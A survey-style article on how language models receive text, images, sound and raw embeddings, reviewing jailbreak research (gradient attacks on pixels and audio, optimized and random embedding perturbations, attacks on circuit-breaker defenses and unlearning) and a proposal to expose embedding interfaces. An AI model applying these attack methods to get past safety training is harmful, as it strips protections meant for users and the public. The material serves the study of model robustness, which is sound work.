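# Continuous and discrete inputs to AI models: worst-case misbehavior and whether to offer embedding interfaces

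## How text, images, sound and vectors enter a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a piece of text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models that their developers have trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The first assistants accepted only typed text, but most now also accept photographs, and some accept recorded speech. Every kind of input must first be converted into vectors, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, because the network computes on one vector for each position in the input.

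The conversion matters for safety because some inputs, called jailbreaks, make a model produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. People found the first jailbreaks by hand, and researchers then wrote programs that repeatedly adjust an input until the model stops refusing. How well these programs work may depend on the type of input, since they can make a pixel very slightly brighter but can only swap a word for another word. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Salesforce AI Research argued in *Vector Prompt Interfaces Should Be Exposed to Enable Customization* that companies that serve models over the internet should let customers send vectors themselves. How risky that would be depends on how vectors enter the network and on what counts as "worse" behavior.

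### Four routes to the same place

Someone who wants a model to explain the warning label on a bottle could type out the label, photograph it, read it aloud or, with the right software, send numbers instead.

If the person types, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that are mostly words or parts of words. Gemma 4, a family of models whose weights anyone can download, has a vocabulary of 262,000 entries (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*). Each token has one row in a large table, the embedding matrix, and a lookup replaces the token with its row. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a map from each token to a vector of *w* numbers, its embedding, so a text of *n* tokens becomes a matrix with *n* rows and *w* columns. Everything after the lookup is arithmetic on that matrix.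 The person chooses which rows appear and in what order, but cannot change the numbers inside a row.

A photograph usually goes through two extra components. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, built an unusually clean example. A vision encoder with about 400 million parameters turns the image into a series of patch vectors. A projector, a small network of about 50 million parameters, then maps each patch vector into the language model's embedding space, and the results stand in the sequence next to the embeddings of the question:

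p(*a* | *x*, *q*) = *f*(*a* | [*P*(*E*(*x*)); emb(*q*)])

Here *x* is the image, *q* the question, *a* the answer, *E* the encoder, *P* the projector and *f* the language model. The semicolon joins the two sequences end to end. The language model was GLM-5.2, which has 743 billion parameters and cannot process images by itself. Lee and colleagues kept its weights fixed and trained only the projector. On MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with pictures, the combined system scored 56.8 percent with the images and 42.3 percent without them. So a network built only for text can make good use of vectors that correspond to no token, and its arithmetic does not restrict the input to rows of the embedding table.

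Models differ in how much they process images and sound before turning them into embeddings. The smaller Gemma 4 models pass sound through an audio encoder in chunks of 40 milliseconds and send its output directly to the language model. The 12-billion-parameter version has no encoders. A single matrix multiplication turns each raw patch of 48 by 48 pixels into an embedding, and another projection does the same for the 640 sound samples in each chunk. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) finds that the early layers of the language model do the encoder's work instead, with representations that most resemble speech sounds at layer 8 and whole words at layer 9. The vectors that come from images and sound are usually called "soft tokens". In *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), which describes a related model, they are interleaved with the text embeddings in one sequence.

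Vector quantization turns the image or sound into tokens proper. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, set out the procedure for images. An encoder produces vectors *h*₁ to *h*_T. A learned codebook holds *K* fixed vectors *e*₁ to *e*_K, and the quantizer replaces each *h*ᵢ with the nearest of them:

*q*ᵢ = the *k* for which ‖*h*ᵢ − *e*ₖ‖ is smallest

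The output is a list of entry numbers, much like tokenized text. This step is piecewise constant because all vectors with the same nearest entry give the same token. A small change to the image therefore often leaves every token unchanged, and a token changes only when its vector's nearest entry changes.

Speech can also enter as discrete tokens. The system in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) splits sound into 25 frames a second and represents each frame with 20 tokens, one from each of 20 codebooks. Each codebook encodes what the previous ones left over. The model looks up each token in its own table and adds the 20 results. A small network then combines every four frames into one input embedding, so each position the main network receives represents 80 tokens. The channel is still discrete because every token comes from a finite list, but it is much richer than a line of text.

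In the last route, the sender supplies the rows of the matrix directly, without a tokenizer, encoder or codebook. A service that accepts these rows has an embedding interface. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can already supply rows this way, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn et al., 2023) points out, but commercial services usually accept only natural language.

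### Soft prompts

Random numbers in place of a prompt would mostly produce nonsense, so a customer with an embedding interface needs a way to find useful ones. The standard way is to train a soft prompt, a short sequence of embeddings found by optimization and placed before or after the user's text. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) gives the simplest method. It puts *p* extra rows, *P*, in front of a text's embedding matrix, *X*, to make [*P*; *X*]. Each training step runs the frozen model on [*P*; *X*], measures how much probability it gives to the correct answer, and computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change in *P* most increases that probability. The step then moves *P* slightly in that direction, and the next step uses new examples. Lester and colleagues ran 30,000 steps with 32 examples each, changing only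 *P*.

The largest model Lester and colleagues used has 11 billion parameters, while a soft prompt of five vectors for it contains only 20,480 numbers. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, soft prompts with the default 100 vectors matched the quality of retraining all of that model's weights. The starting values of *P* (random numbers, embeddings of common words, or embeddings of the answer labels) mattered a lot for small models and hardly at all for the largest, which also did well with a single vector. When training began from answer labels, those labels often remained the nearest tokens to the finished vectors, but Lester and colleagues could not otherwise interpret the trained prompts.

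Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, because the calculation runs backwards through every layer. A customer who can send vectors but cannot inspect the model must find good values some other way. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the interface (what the model accepts) separately from the optimization method (how someone finds good values).

Soft prompts and image vectors are closely related, and the survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) grouped them together. In one early vision system, the prefix is a representation of the input image, so it changes with every example, whereas an ordinary soft prompt stays fixed for a whole task.

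### In what sense pixels are continuous

Strictly speaking, pixels are discrete. The images in the experiments of Lee and colleagues are ordinary 8-bit files, in which each color value takes one of 256 levels. A patch of 48 by 48 pixels in three colors has 6,912 such values, so the number of possible patches is finite, at 256 to the power 6,912. Embeddings are also finite in number once a computer stores each entry in 16 bits. How many bits an attacker controls through each channel is a separate question from how the channel responds to small changes.

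Input types differ in whether a small step from one permitted input lands on another. In an image, raising one color value by a single level, 1/255 of the range, gives another permitted input and shifts the model's output probabilities slightly, by roughly the amount the gradient predicts. An attacker can therefore compute the gradient, move thousands of pixels a little in the direction it gives, round to the nearest levels and repeat. For this reason, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) refer to "(near) continuous-domain pixels" in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*

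Gradients are less useful for attacking token inputs. The gradient at a token's embedding is easy to compute, but a small step from there reaches a vector that belongs to no token, and the nearest token is usually the original one. The attacker has to switch to a different token some distance away, and the gradient is poor at predicting the effect of such a large change. A "continuous channel" is therefore one whose steps are fine enough for gradients to be useful.

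The direction of the steps matters as much as their size. A sister model, GLM-5.3, scored 63.2 percent on test images to which Lee and colleagues had added random noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of the full brightness range, against 62.9 percent on the clean images. Random changes largely cancel out, but an attacker chooses changes that all push the same score in the same direction.

### The worst case over a set of inputs

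Let *H*(*x*) be a number that grows with the harm in the model's response to input *x*, and let *S* be a set of permitted inputs. The worst case over *S* is

*W*(*S*) = max *H*(*x*) over all *x* in *S*

For an infinite set, "max" means the least upper bound. Carlini and colleagues used a crude *H*, which is 1 if the response contains any word on a list of toxic words and 0 otherwise. For a model that samples its answers at random, they suggest checking whether the probability of such a response exceeds some threshold. In both cases, *W* does not measure how the model usually behaves. A model that refuses a billion harmful requests and complies with one has the same *W* as a model that never refuses.

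Now fix a length *n*. Let *V* be the set of all sequences of *n* vectors, and *T* the set of those sequences in which every vector is a row of the embedding matrix. *T* is part of *V*, so the maximum over *V* runs over every candidate in *T* and many more:

*W*(*T*) ≤ *W*(*V*)

Any harmful text is also a harmful sequence of embeddings, since one can look up the embeddings of its tokens and send those. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) used the same reasoning about useful prompts, arguing that a discrete prompt can do no better than the best freely chosen embeddings because it has to match the embeddings of real words exactly. A person typing into a chat window cannot send everything in *T*, because the service adds markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, and the user cannot change them.

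The argument is valid, but it allows for there being no gap between token and vector inputs, and it compares only sequences of the same length. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) measured the gap in a setting small enough to search completely. They trained small networks to predict coin flips, then looked for the six-position prefix that would best prepare a network for a coin that comes up heads a fifth of the time. None of the 64 possible token prefixes brought the network to the best achievable prediction, but a soft prompt of the same length did, so a gap can exist. However, they also show that, for an ideal predictor, a long enough token prefix would be sufficient for a task of this kind. When the target was a mixture of two coins, soft prompts fell short as well. The experiment gives little idea of how wide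 the gap is in a model with a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, because it used only two symbols and measured prediction quality rather than harm.

Let *I* be the set of all vector sequences that some image produces after passing through the encoder and projector. *I* lies inside *V*, so *W*(*I*) ≤ *W*(*V*), but neither *I* nor *T* contains the other. Lee and colleagues compared the average image vector with the average text vector by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity was 0.02 at the input and rose to 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 by layer 77, as the network processed the two together. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) also reports low similarity, only about 0.1 between most patches and their closest word. Image vectors are also far longer than text vectors, often by a factor of ten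 to a hundred, according to *LatentLens* (2026). However, *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) presents evidence that image vectors partly align with the text embedding space from the start. The sets are still distinct, because a vector can partly align with that space without being close to a row of the table.

The encoder limits what an attacker can do with an image, because there may be no pixels that produce a particular vector at a particular position. A successful image attack therefore proves that harmful embedding sequences exist, but a failed one doesn't rule them out. Neither result establishes anything about text, because no inequality relates *W*(*I*) to *W*(*T*). Quantized images form another set inside *V*, limited to the embeddings that sequences of codebook entries can produce.

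### Existence, search and access

"Vectors are more dangerous than text" can mean that harmful vector inputs exist where harmful texts do not, that they are easier to find, or that more people are able to send them. Each claim needs different evidence, and much of the disagreement about embedding interfaces comes from treating them as the same claim.

*W*(*S*) depends on which inputs exist, not on whether anyone can find them. The same is true of a certificate, which is a proof that no input within a stated set changes the model's safe behavior. Carlini and colleagues used GPT-2, an early language model, to show that attacks often miss inputs that exist. They put huge numbers of short token sequences in front of ordinary text and recorded the rare ones that made the model produce an unusual next token. This gave them test cases that were known to have solutions. They then ran two published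 attack programs on these cases. The better program solved 11 percent, and 31 percent when it could use ten times as many tokens. From the attack results alone, they might have concluded that the model was robust.

Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether any token prompt of reasonable length brings a given model to a given level of performance is NP-complete, and that finding the best such prompt is NP-hard. Both results hold even when the task is a single question and answer. The proof encodes a standard logic puzzle in a transformer built for the purpose. It shows that no efficient method works for every model unless P equals NP, but it does not show that the models people actually use are hard to search. Gradient steps on embeddings are not generally guaranteed to find the maximum either.

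Access covers both what a sender can learn about the model and what they can put into it. With white-box access, a person holds the weights and can compute gradients. With query-only access, a person can only send inputs and observe outputs. Yang and colleagues assume query-only access for their proposed interface, with limits on the number of queries and some monitoring. This combination is odd because the customer can send the largest set of inputs but learns the least about the model. Someone who runs a downloaded model can use any input in *V* and compute gradients, whatever any company decides about its interface.

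*S* also depends on who the attacker is. Carlini and colleagues distinguish a malicious user, who wants the model to break its developer's rules, from a malicious third party, who plants material in an email that an honest user's assistant will later process. The user doesn't need to hide the attack and can send an image of pure static. The third party may have to keep a picture looking normal, which shrinks *S* to images close to some innocent original. Bhagwatkar and colleagues, for example, test changes of at most 2 or 4 levels out of 255 per color value. Mainly the malicious user can supply free vectors, because emails and web pages carry text and pictures, not embeddings. A third party could supply them if a customer installed a soft prompt that the third party had trained.

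## The case that continuous inputs make misbehavior easier to force

The researchers who built the first attacks on images and embeddings argued mainly that continuous inputs make misbehavior easier to find. Safety training changes what a model usually does, but an attacker needs only one exception. In text, the attacker has to search for it among separate tokens, while with pixels or vectors the gradient shows a useful direction at every step. These researchers were pessimistic because years of work on image classifiers had done little to stop the same kind of attack. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Soft Prompt Threats* that robustness against continuous attacks "has remained out of reach for nearly a decade". On this view, a model that accepts continuous input has the same unsolved problem, however well it refuses typed requests.

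### Text and images against the same model

Carlini and colleagues ran both kinds of attack in 2023. For text, they took harmless conversations from a public dataset and chose a toxic phrase of one to three tokens that the model should never produce. An attack program could add up to 30 tokens to the user's message, before or after the question. The two programs they tried were ARCA, which changes one token at a time, and GBDA, which adjusts a probability distribution over tokens and samples from it.

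On GPT-2, which had no safety training, ARCA forced the phrase in 84 percent of cases when the tokens it added came after the question. On Vicuna, a chat model whose developers had tuned it to avoid toxic replies, ARCA succeeded in 8 percent of cases and GBDA in 1 percent.

The Vicuna results could mean that the model was robust or that the attack programs were poor. The two programs, ARCA and GBDA, solved only 11.1 percent and 3.1 percent of the GPT-2 test cases with known solutions. The tests covered only GPT-2 because brute force takes a lot of compute, but GPT-2 was also the easiest of the models to attack, so these programs' failures give no assurance that Vicuna is robust.

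For the image attack, they first wrote the whole system as one differentiable program, from the pixels through the vision encoder to the language model's output probabilities. A computer can then work out how a slight change in any pixel would change the output. (Models that turn images into tokens, such as Meta's Chameleon, break this chain at the rounding step.) They next chose the opening words of a harmful reply, *t*₁ to *t*ₘ, and defined a loss that falls as those words become more likely:

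*L*(*x*) = −[log p(*t*₁ | *x*, *q*) + log p(*t*₂ | *x*, *q*, *t*₁) + … + log p(*t*ₘ | *x*, *q*, *t*₁ … *t*ₘ₋₁)]

Here *x* is the image and *q* the conversation. Each term is computed as if the model had already produced the earlier target words, so one pass through the network gives the whole sum. Carlini and colleagues found that a model that begins a harmful reply tends to continue it, so the attack needs to force only the opening.

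The program started from an image of random static. At each step it computed the gradient of *L* with respect to every pixel, changed the pixel values slightly in the direction that lowers *L*, and brought any that had left the permitted range back into it. This method, projected gradient descent, is the standard attack on image classifiers. There was no practical limit on how far the image could change. The program stopped when the attack succeeded or after 500 steps.

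The attack succeeded every time on two versions of Mini GPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter, all open models that combine a vision encoder with a language model. LLaVA was the easiest to attack, as its images had to move an average distance of only 0.86 from the starting static, compared with 2.5 to 3.9 for the others. Carlini and colleagues call LLaVA ten times more vulnerable, but the distances for the other models were only about three to four and a half times as large.

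Mini GPT-4 is the most informative case, because its developers connected a vision encoder to Vicuna without changing Vicuna's weights. The image attacks succeeded every time, even though nearly all the text attacks on the same language model had failed. However, images also gave the attacker far more possible inputs. Thirty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 carry about 450 bits, while a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for vision encoders then, carries about 1.2 million. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much the attacker benefited from adjusting the input smoothly rather than from having a much larger input.

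The word-based test for harm also counted doubtful replies as harmful. In one text attack, Vicuna swore at the user and then added that it was joking. An image attack made a model explain how to get away with murder, but Carlini and colleagues described the advice as rather poor.

They conjectured that a better search program could make aligned models misbehave through text alone, because the image attacks had shown that harmful sequences of embeddings exist and the text programs had missed solutions that were known to exist. The first reason is fairly weak, since the embeddings an image produces may be far from those of any text. The second shows only that the question was open. But the conjecture was right about Vicuna. A month later, other researchers published GCG, a text attack that reached 99 percent on that model. The earlier figure of 8 percent reflected how weak text search was in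 early 2023.

### Optimizing the vectors themselves

An image attacker can reach only the embeddings that the vision encoder is able to produce. Schwinn and colleagues removed this limit by changing embeddings directly, on open models with seven billion parameters. They placed one, five or twenty free vectors, *e*, after the embeddings of a harmful request, *x*, and repeated the update

*e*ₜ₊₁ = *e*ₜ − α · sign(∇*L*(*F*(*x* ‖ *e*ₜ), *y*))

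*F* is the model, ‖ joins two sequences, and *y* is an agreeable opening that restates the request. *L* again measures how improbable that opening is under the model. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so every number in *e* moves by exactly α, which was 0.001. The method doesn't constrain the vectors to stay close to real tokens.

The model produced the agreeable opening after nine steps on average, by which point no number in the input could have moved by more than 0.009. Schwinn and colleagues say comparable text attacks are about ten thousand times slower. Some of the speed came from the sign function. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, the same group's earlier version of the attack took about ten times as many steps without that function.

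The attack comes in two forms. An individual attack finds new vectors for each request. A universal attack finds a single set that lowers the average loss over *N* requests:

minimize (1/*N*) Σᵢ *L*(*F*(*x*ᵢ ‖ *e*), *y*ᵢ)

A universal attack is more worrying, because one person can compute the vectors and others can reuse them on new requests. Schwinn and colleagues optimized vectors on a quarter of their harmful requests and tested them on the rest. For Llama 2, the final vectors worked on 67 to 90 percent of the new requests, depending on the number of vectors used.

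The paper's highest figures, at or near 100 percent, are for a measure called the cumulative success rate. Schwinn and colleagues ran each attack for 200 steps, had the model answer after every tenth step, and counted a request as broken if any answer passed. By this measure, individual attacks with twenty vectors reached 100 percent on Llama 2. When they counted only the first answer after the agreeable opening appeared, the rate was 68.5 percent. With a single vector, the two rates were 89.4 and 53.8 percent.

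Scoring each request by the most harmful of about twenty answers raises almost any success rate. If each answer independently had a one-in-ten chance of success, 88 percent of requests would count as broken. Schwinn and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a model should not give a harmful answer however often someone asks. The measure is reasonable for worst-case behavior, since a person with the weights can read twenty answers and keep the worst. But comparing the result with that of a text attack that had one attempt is misleading.

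Two further choices helped the attack. The test for harm looked only for stock refusal phrases, so nonsense could count as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues also inserted the agreeable opening themselves and let the model continue from there. Someone running their own copy of a model can do the same, but a person typing into a chat window usually can't.

Schwinn and colleagues also compared universal vectors with fine-tuning (training the weights further), the other way to remove an open model's refusals with little computation. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on Llama 2 reached 88.8 percent. The vectors matched that after 30 steps, reached 93.6 percent after 90, and needed less memory. The comparison somewhat favors the vectors, because the researchers optimized them on requests from the benchmark itself but fine-tuned the model on 100 conversations from a different dataset. Both methods require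 the weights. For an open model, vector attacks reduce the computing resources needed for misuse but give an attacker little that fine-tuning did not already offer.

### Facts a model was supposed to have forgotten

Developers sometimes try to delete knowledge from a trained model, a process called unlearning. Researchers at Microsoft had retrained a copy of Llama 2 to forget Harry Potter, and Schwinn and colleagues attacked it with 55 questions about the books. The original model answered 34.5 percent correctly and the retrained one 3.6 percent. The attack pushed the retrained model toward starting its replies with words that introduced an answer but didn't contain it. Under the best version of the attack, the model answered 30.9 percent correctly.

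That figure again counts a question as a success if any of many attempts succeeded, and the best version also read out guesses from the model's intermediate layers. Using only the model's normal output, the best attack recovered 25.5 percent over 100 steps. Asking each question 100 times with no attack, at a setting that makes the answers more random, recovered 27.8 percent, so repetition alone could account for most of the recovery. The vectors improved single attempts, which succeeded 9.7 percent of the time once the agreeable opening had appeared, compared with 3.6 percent for random sampling.

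*Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) raised a more basic objection, that vectors can make a model output text it never learned. Chen and colleagues used questions about invented authors to compare models trained on the answers, models trained on the answers and then made to unlearn them, and models never trained on them. All of them needed about three vectors to produce the answers. A single optimized vector, with nothing else in the input, could force models to print strings of 150 random characters, and ten vectors were enough for more than 400.

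This objection does not fully apply to the Harry Potter result, because the optimization targets in that experiment did not include the answer. Chen and colleagues optimized for the answer itself, so their vectors could have supplied it to the model.

The random strings show how much more control a vector gives than a token. A string of 150 characters, each chosen from 94 possibilities, contains about 983 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 supplies 17 bits, so an attacker would need at least 58 tokens to be able to force any such string, even with a perfect search. At equal length, vectors can therefore force outputs that tokens can't. But an attacker who wants harmful advice rarely needs an exact string, because many different replies would do.

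### Sound

An audio recording, like an image, is a long list of numbers that an attacker can change in small steps. *I am bad* (2025) applied the image method directly to audio, using gradient descent to alter an ordinary recording so that the model would be more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences. It left the text prompt empty during optimization so that the finished recording could accompany any request.

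The strongest results come from Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Tokens Suffice*. They had a speech synthesizer read out 50 harmful requests in two voices, then added a small disturbance, δ, to each recording. Their loss has three parts:

*L* = (average loss on the target opening) + λ‖δ‖² + μ · p(stop)

The second part keeps the disturbance quiet. The third penalizes the model for ending its reply right after the agreeable opening, which safety training often teaches it to do. Fang and colleagues built the target from the phrases with which each model normally begins its answers, instead of writing one opening by hand.

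Qwen3-Omni, an open model with 30 billion parameters, complied with none of the spoken requests before the attack and with 87 percent after it, as judged by a second language model. On the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni, the rate rose from 1 to 65 percent. LLaMA-Omni already complied with 49 percent of the requests without any attack, so its rise to 71 percent is weaker evidence of the attack's effect.

The gradient was very uneven along the recording. On Qwen3-Omni, about a sixth of the time segments held 90 percent of the gradient's energy. When Fang and colleagues updated only the most sensitive quarter of the segments at each step, the attack still reached an 86 percent success rate, and the disturbance had only about a hundredth of the speech's power.

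Gradient access alone did not guarantee compliance. SpeechGuard, an older attack, also used gradients on the whole recording and got past Qwen3-Omni's refusals every time, but the judge found compliance in only 42 percent of the replies. AdvWave, which according to *JALMBench* (2025) optimizes discrete audio tokens and then turns them back into sound, reached 45 percent on Qwen3-Omni and 4 percent on Qwen2.5-Omni. Success also depended on when the optimization stopped. Fang and colleagues normally stopped once the model gave the target opening a probability of about 0.9 per token. Stopping at 0.7 cut the success rate on Qwen3-Omni from 87 to 32 percent.

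### Newer open models and stricter judges

Work from 2026 repeats the embedding attacks on newer models and checks the replies more carefully. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, left the length of the prompt alone and adjusted the embeddings of the request's own words, *E*, starting from their original values, *E*₀:

*L* = (loss on the target opening) + λ‖*E* − *E*₀‖²

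The second term kept the vectors so close to their starting points that the nearest token to every finished vector was still the original word. Rounding the vectors to tokens would return the plain harmful request, so vectors that get past a model's refusals can lie very close to text that the model refuses.

Li and colleagues counted a reply as harmful only if GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both judged it harmful. The table gives the results, in percent, on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. GCG and BEAST search over text, and the column for added vectors gives results for the attack from *Soft Prompt Threats*.

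| Model | GCG | BEAST | Added vectors | Adjusted request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 29 | 25 | 46 | 79 |
| Llama 2 7B | 38 | 6 | 49 | 72 |
| Qwen3 4B | 8 | 5 | 18 | 73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23 | 15 | 18 | 76 |

The last column supports the view that models are easier to attack through vectors than through text, and on Qwen3 the gap is very large. But the two vector attacks differ about as much as vectors differ from text, and on Llama 3.2 the text attack GCG did better than the added vectors. The adjusted-request attack also got up to four passes at each request, with a new target after every failure, while the other attacks got one. The extra passes raised its success rate by 19 to 38 percentage points, as measured by a keyword test.

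The judges' scores also suggest that the older results were too high. On Llama 3.2, the added vectors scored 83 percent when graded by keywords and 18 percent when graded by the judges. Many replies avoided the stock refusals but contained nothing harmful. One model, attacked through its adjusted request, agreed to explain how to make a bomb but then listed flour, salt and baking powder.

Keyword tests err in the other direction too, by counting a harmful reply as a failure if it contains a listed word such as "illegal". This may explain why, of the twelve requests that Schwinn and colleagues reported in 2024 as never succeeding on Mistral, eleven contain that word.

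*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses no gradients. Dubey and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of a harmful request and tried again with new noise if the model refused. Random noise in embeddings disrupts refusals, although random noise in pixels hardly affected GLM-5.3's test scores. The model still refuses if there is too little noise and produces gibberish if there is too much, so they first searched for the best level for each model.

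On six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, this method eventually produced an unsafe reply to all 100 requests in a standard test set. This result again counts a request as a success if any one attempt worked. Five of the models needed at most 16 attempts for any request, and the sixth, Qwen2.5, needed up to 160. The average success rate was 81 percent for optimized soft prompts, 75 percent for an improved version of GCG, and 48 percent for the plain requests.

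The average for plain requests is so high because two models, Mistral and SmolLM3, hardly ever refused. Across the other four, plain requests averaged 23 percent, improved GCG 66 percent and soft prompts 79 percent. Vectors still succeed more often than text, but the difference is far smaller than the gap between 100 and 8 percent that Carlini and colleagues reported in 2023. Some of the requests that succeeded only with noise are also mild. On Llama 3.1, they include a treatment plan for a patient with AIDS and a program that recommends investments.

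The success of random noise complicates the original argument, which relied on gradients. With random noise, the continuous channel seems to help by allowing endless slight variants of the same request, some of which don't trigger a refusal.

### Small models, light defenses and full access

Skeptics can object that these models were small and lightly defended, and that the attackers had the weights. They are largely right about size, since nearly all the models here other than Qwen3-Omni have fewer than ten billion parameters. Vicuna and Llama 2 are also years behind current systems. None of the experiments made a leading commercial model produce harmful content through images, sound or vectors, so they cannot show that such models have the same weakness.

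The evidence on defenses is less reassuring. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced a method that trains a model to divert its internal states when it begins to produce harmful content. In its tests, embedding attacks succeeded against two protected language models only 15.7 and 9.6 percent of the time. The method also made a vision model much more resistant to gradient attacks through images. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) changed the embedding attack's optimizer and starting point and let it generate several answers, which raised the success rate to 100 percent on both language models. This is another generous count, because the attack had several chances to succeed, but the low original figures clearly came partly from a badly tuned attack.

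Letting a model reason longer before answering gives some protection. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) used soft prompts to make a model give wrong answers to arithmetic problems, such as the correct product plus one. More reasoning helped the defender on nearly all tasks, though soft prompts with enough vectors remained "quite effective". *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found a similar benefit against image attacks by people who had the model's weights, mostly in models that were already fairly robust. Neither result suggests that longer reasoning closes the gap between continuous and discrete inputs.

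The skeptics' best point is that, apart from random noise, every attack described here on pixels, sound or vectors needs gradients, and therefore the weights. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* itself calls embedding attacks "unrealistically strong" as a test of proprietary models. The objection does not apply to models that anyone can download, since every attacker has the weights. Customers of an embedding interface would have no gradients, so they could not run most of these attacks directly. They could still add random noise, which requires only changing the vectors and seeing the replies.

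## The case for letting customers send vectors

Yang and colleagues argue that customers of a commercial service should be able to send vectors even though they will not have gradients. They want customers to be able to customize the model. For example, a company that uses a language model to sort insurance claims wants the model to apply the company's own categories every time, and it usually has past cases that show the right answer. It needs a way to use those cases to improve the behavior of a model it doesn't own.

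### Long prompts and many model versions

Most companies customize a model by writing instructions. Yang and colleagues describe how developers add a sentence or an example when the model gets a case wrong, until the prompt is long, hard to maintain and suited to only one dataset. The model has to process the whole prompt for every request, which takes time and money and leaves less room for the customer's documents. Answers can also get worse as the important instructions become a smaller part of the prompt.

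The usual alternative is fine-tuning, which Yang and colleagues recommend for a few stable and valuable tasks. They think it is too slow for a large and changing set of tasks. Every change requires another round of training, testing and deployment, and the company must track many versions of the model. Training also needs much more memory than ordinary use, because computing a gradient requires the intermediate results from every layer.

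With soft prompts, the provider could run one shared model, and each request would carry a short block of vectors for its task. Yang and colleagues propose a restricted interface that accepts a fixed number of these vectors alongside the input embeddings and lets customers store and reuse the vectors. Yang and colleagues would keep text prompts available and do not claim that vectors always work better.

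### The sentiment experiment

Their main evidence comes from one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, and one task, SST-5, which involves rating the sentiment of sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale. They varied the number of labeled examples and compared three kinds of prompt. A handwritten prompt did about equally well throughout. A text prompt written by TextGrad, a program that improves prompts using a language model's criticism, improved with the first examples, then leveled off. A soft prompt kept improving over the whole range.

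Yang and colleagues conclude that the limit came from text itself, not from the search for a good prompt. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations, because the soft prompt was optimized with gradients while TextGrad relied only on written criticism. A better text optimizer might have kept improving for longer. The task also suits vectors, because the line between "negative" and "very negative" depends on the labelers' habits, which are easier to learn from thousands of examples than to describe in a paragraph.

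Customers of the proposed interface would not have the gradients that produced this result. Yang and colleagues therefore call it a "diagnostic upper bound" and concede that methods without gradients generally do worse. They did not measure what customers would get without gradients, so their curve shows only the most a customer could hope for.

The upper bound may even be for a different interface. Yang and colleagues cite a 2022 paper on P-tuning v2 for their tuning method. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) explains that P-tuning v2 inserts new trainable vectors at every layer of the network. The proposed interface would accept vectors only at the input. Yang and colleagues describe their vectors as a prefix to the input, so they may have used a simpler version, but their paper leaves this unclear.

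Yang and colleagues also examined attention, the weights that determine how much each position in the input draws on the others. They placed 32 learned vectors before a review and plotted the attention at layers 12 and 20. At both layers, the review's words drew broadly on the vectors. With the TextGrad prompt, the review's words drew mainly on nearby words, and much of the remaining attention went to the marker that begins every input. They see this as a sign that vectors act as a lasting control signal, while the model treats a text prompt as ordinary text.

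The attention maps are weak evidence for that conclusion. They come from the same single task, and a position can receive a lot of attention without changing the answer much. A more direct test would be to block attention to the vectors and measure how far accuracy falls.

### Comparisons with better text and small adapters

Text optimizers have improved since TextGrad. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) had a language model read full records of attempts at a task, including error messages and graders' comments, work out what had gone wrong, and rewrite the prompt. GEPA keeps prompts that do best on at least one example, so that useful ideas in prompts with poor average scores aren't lost. On six tasks with Qwen3 8B, including mathematics and multi-step question answering, it beat a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights by 6 percent on average, with up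 to 35 times fewer trial runs. Agrawal and colleagues did not test soft prompts, but their results make it less likely that text prompts have a low limit on performance for every kind of task. GEPA also needs no new interface, and they ran it on GPT-4.1 Mini, a closed model.

Vectors have done better on visual tasks. *Your Model Already Knows*, a paper from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, tested how well Qwen3-VL-8B could find objects in 20 sets of specialist pictures, such as aerial photographs and medical scans, with only ten labeled images for each set. It compared text prompts and soft prompts with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small extra matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The score runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding the right objects and drawing accurate boxes around them.

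| Method | Numbers trained | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the objects only | 0 | 10.8 |
| Handwritten instructions | 0 | 11.3 |
| GEPA (optimized text) | 0 | 11.6 |
| DetPO (optimized text) | 0 | 12.5 |
| Soft prompt of 1 to 3 vectors | 7,168 on average | 14.2 |
| Best LoRA setting | 174.6 million | 14.2 |
| Specialist detector, fine-tuned | 172 million | 35.7 |

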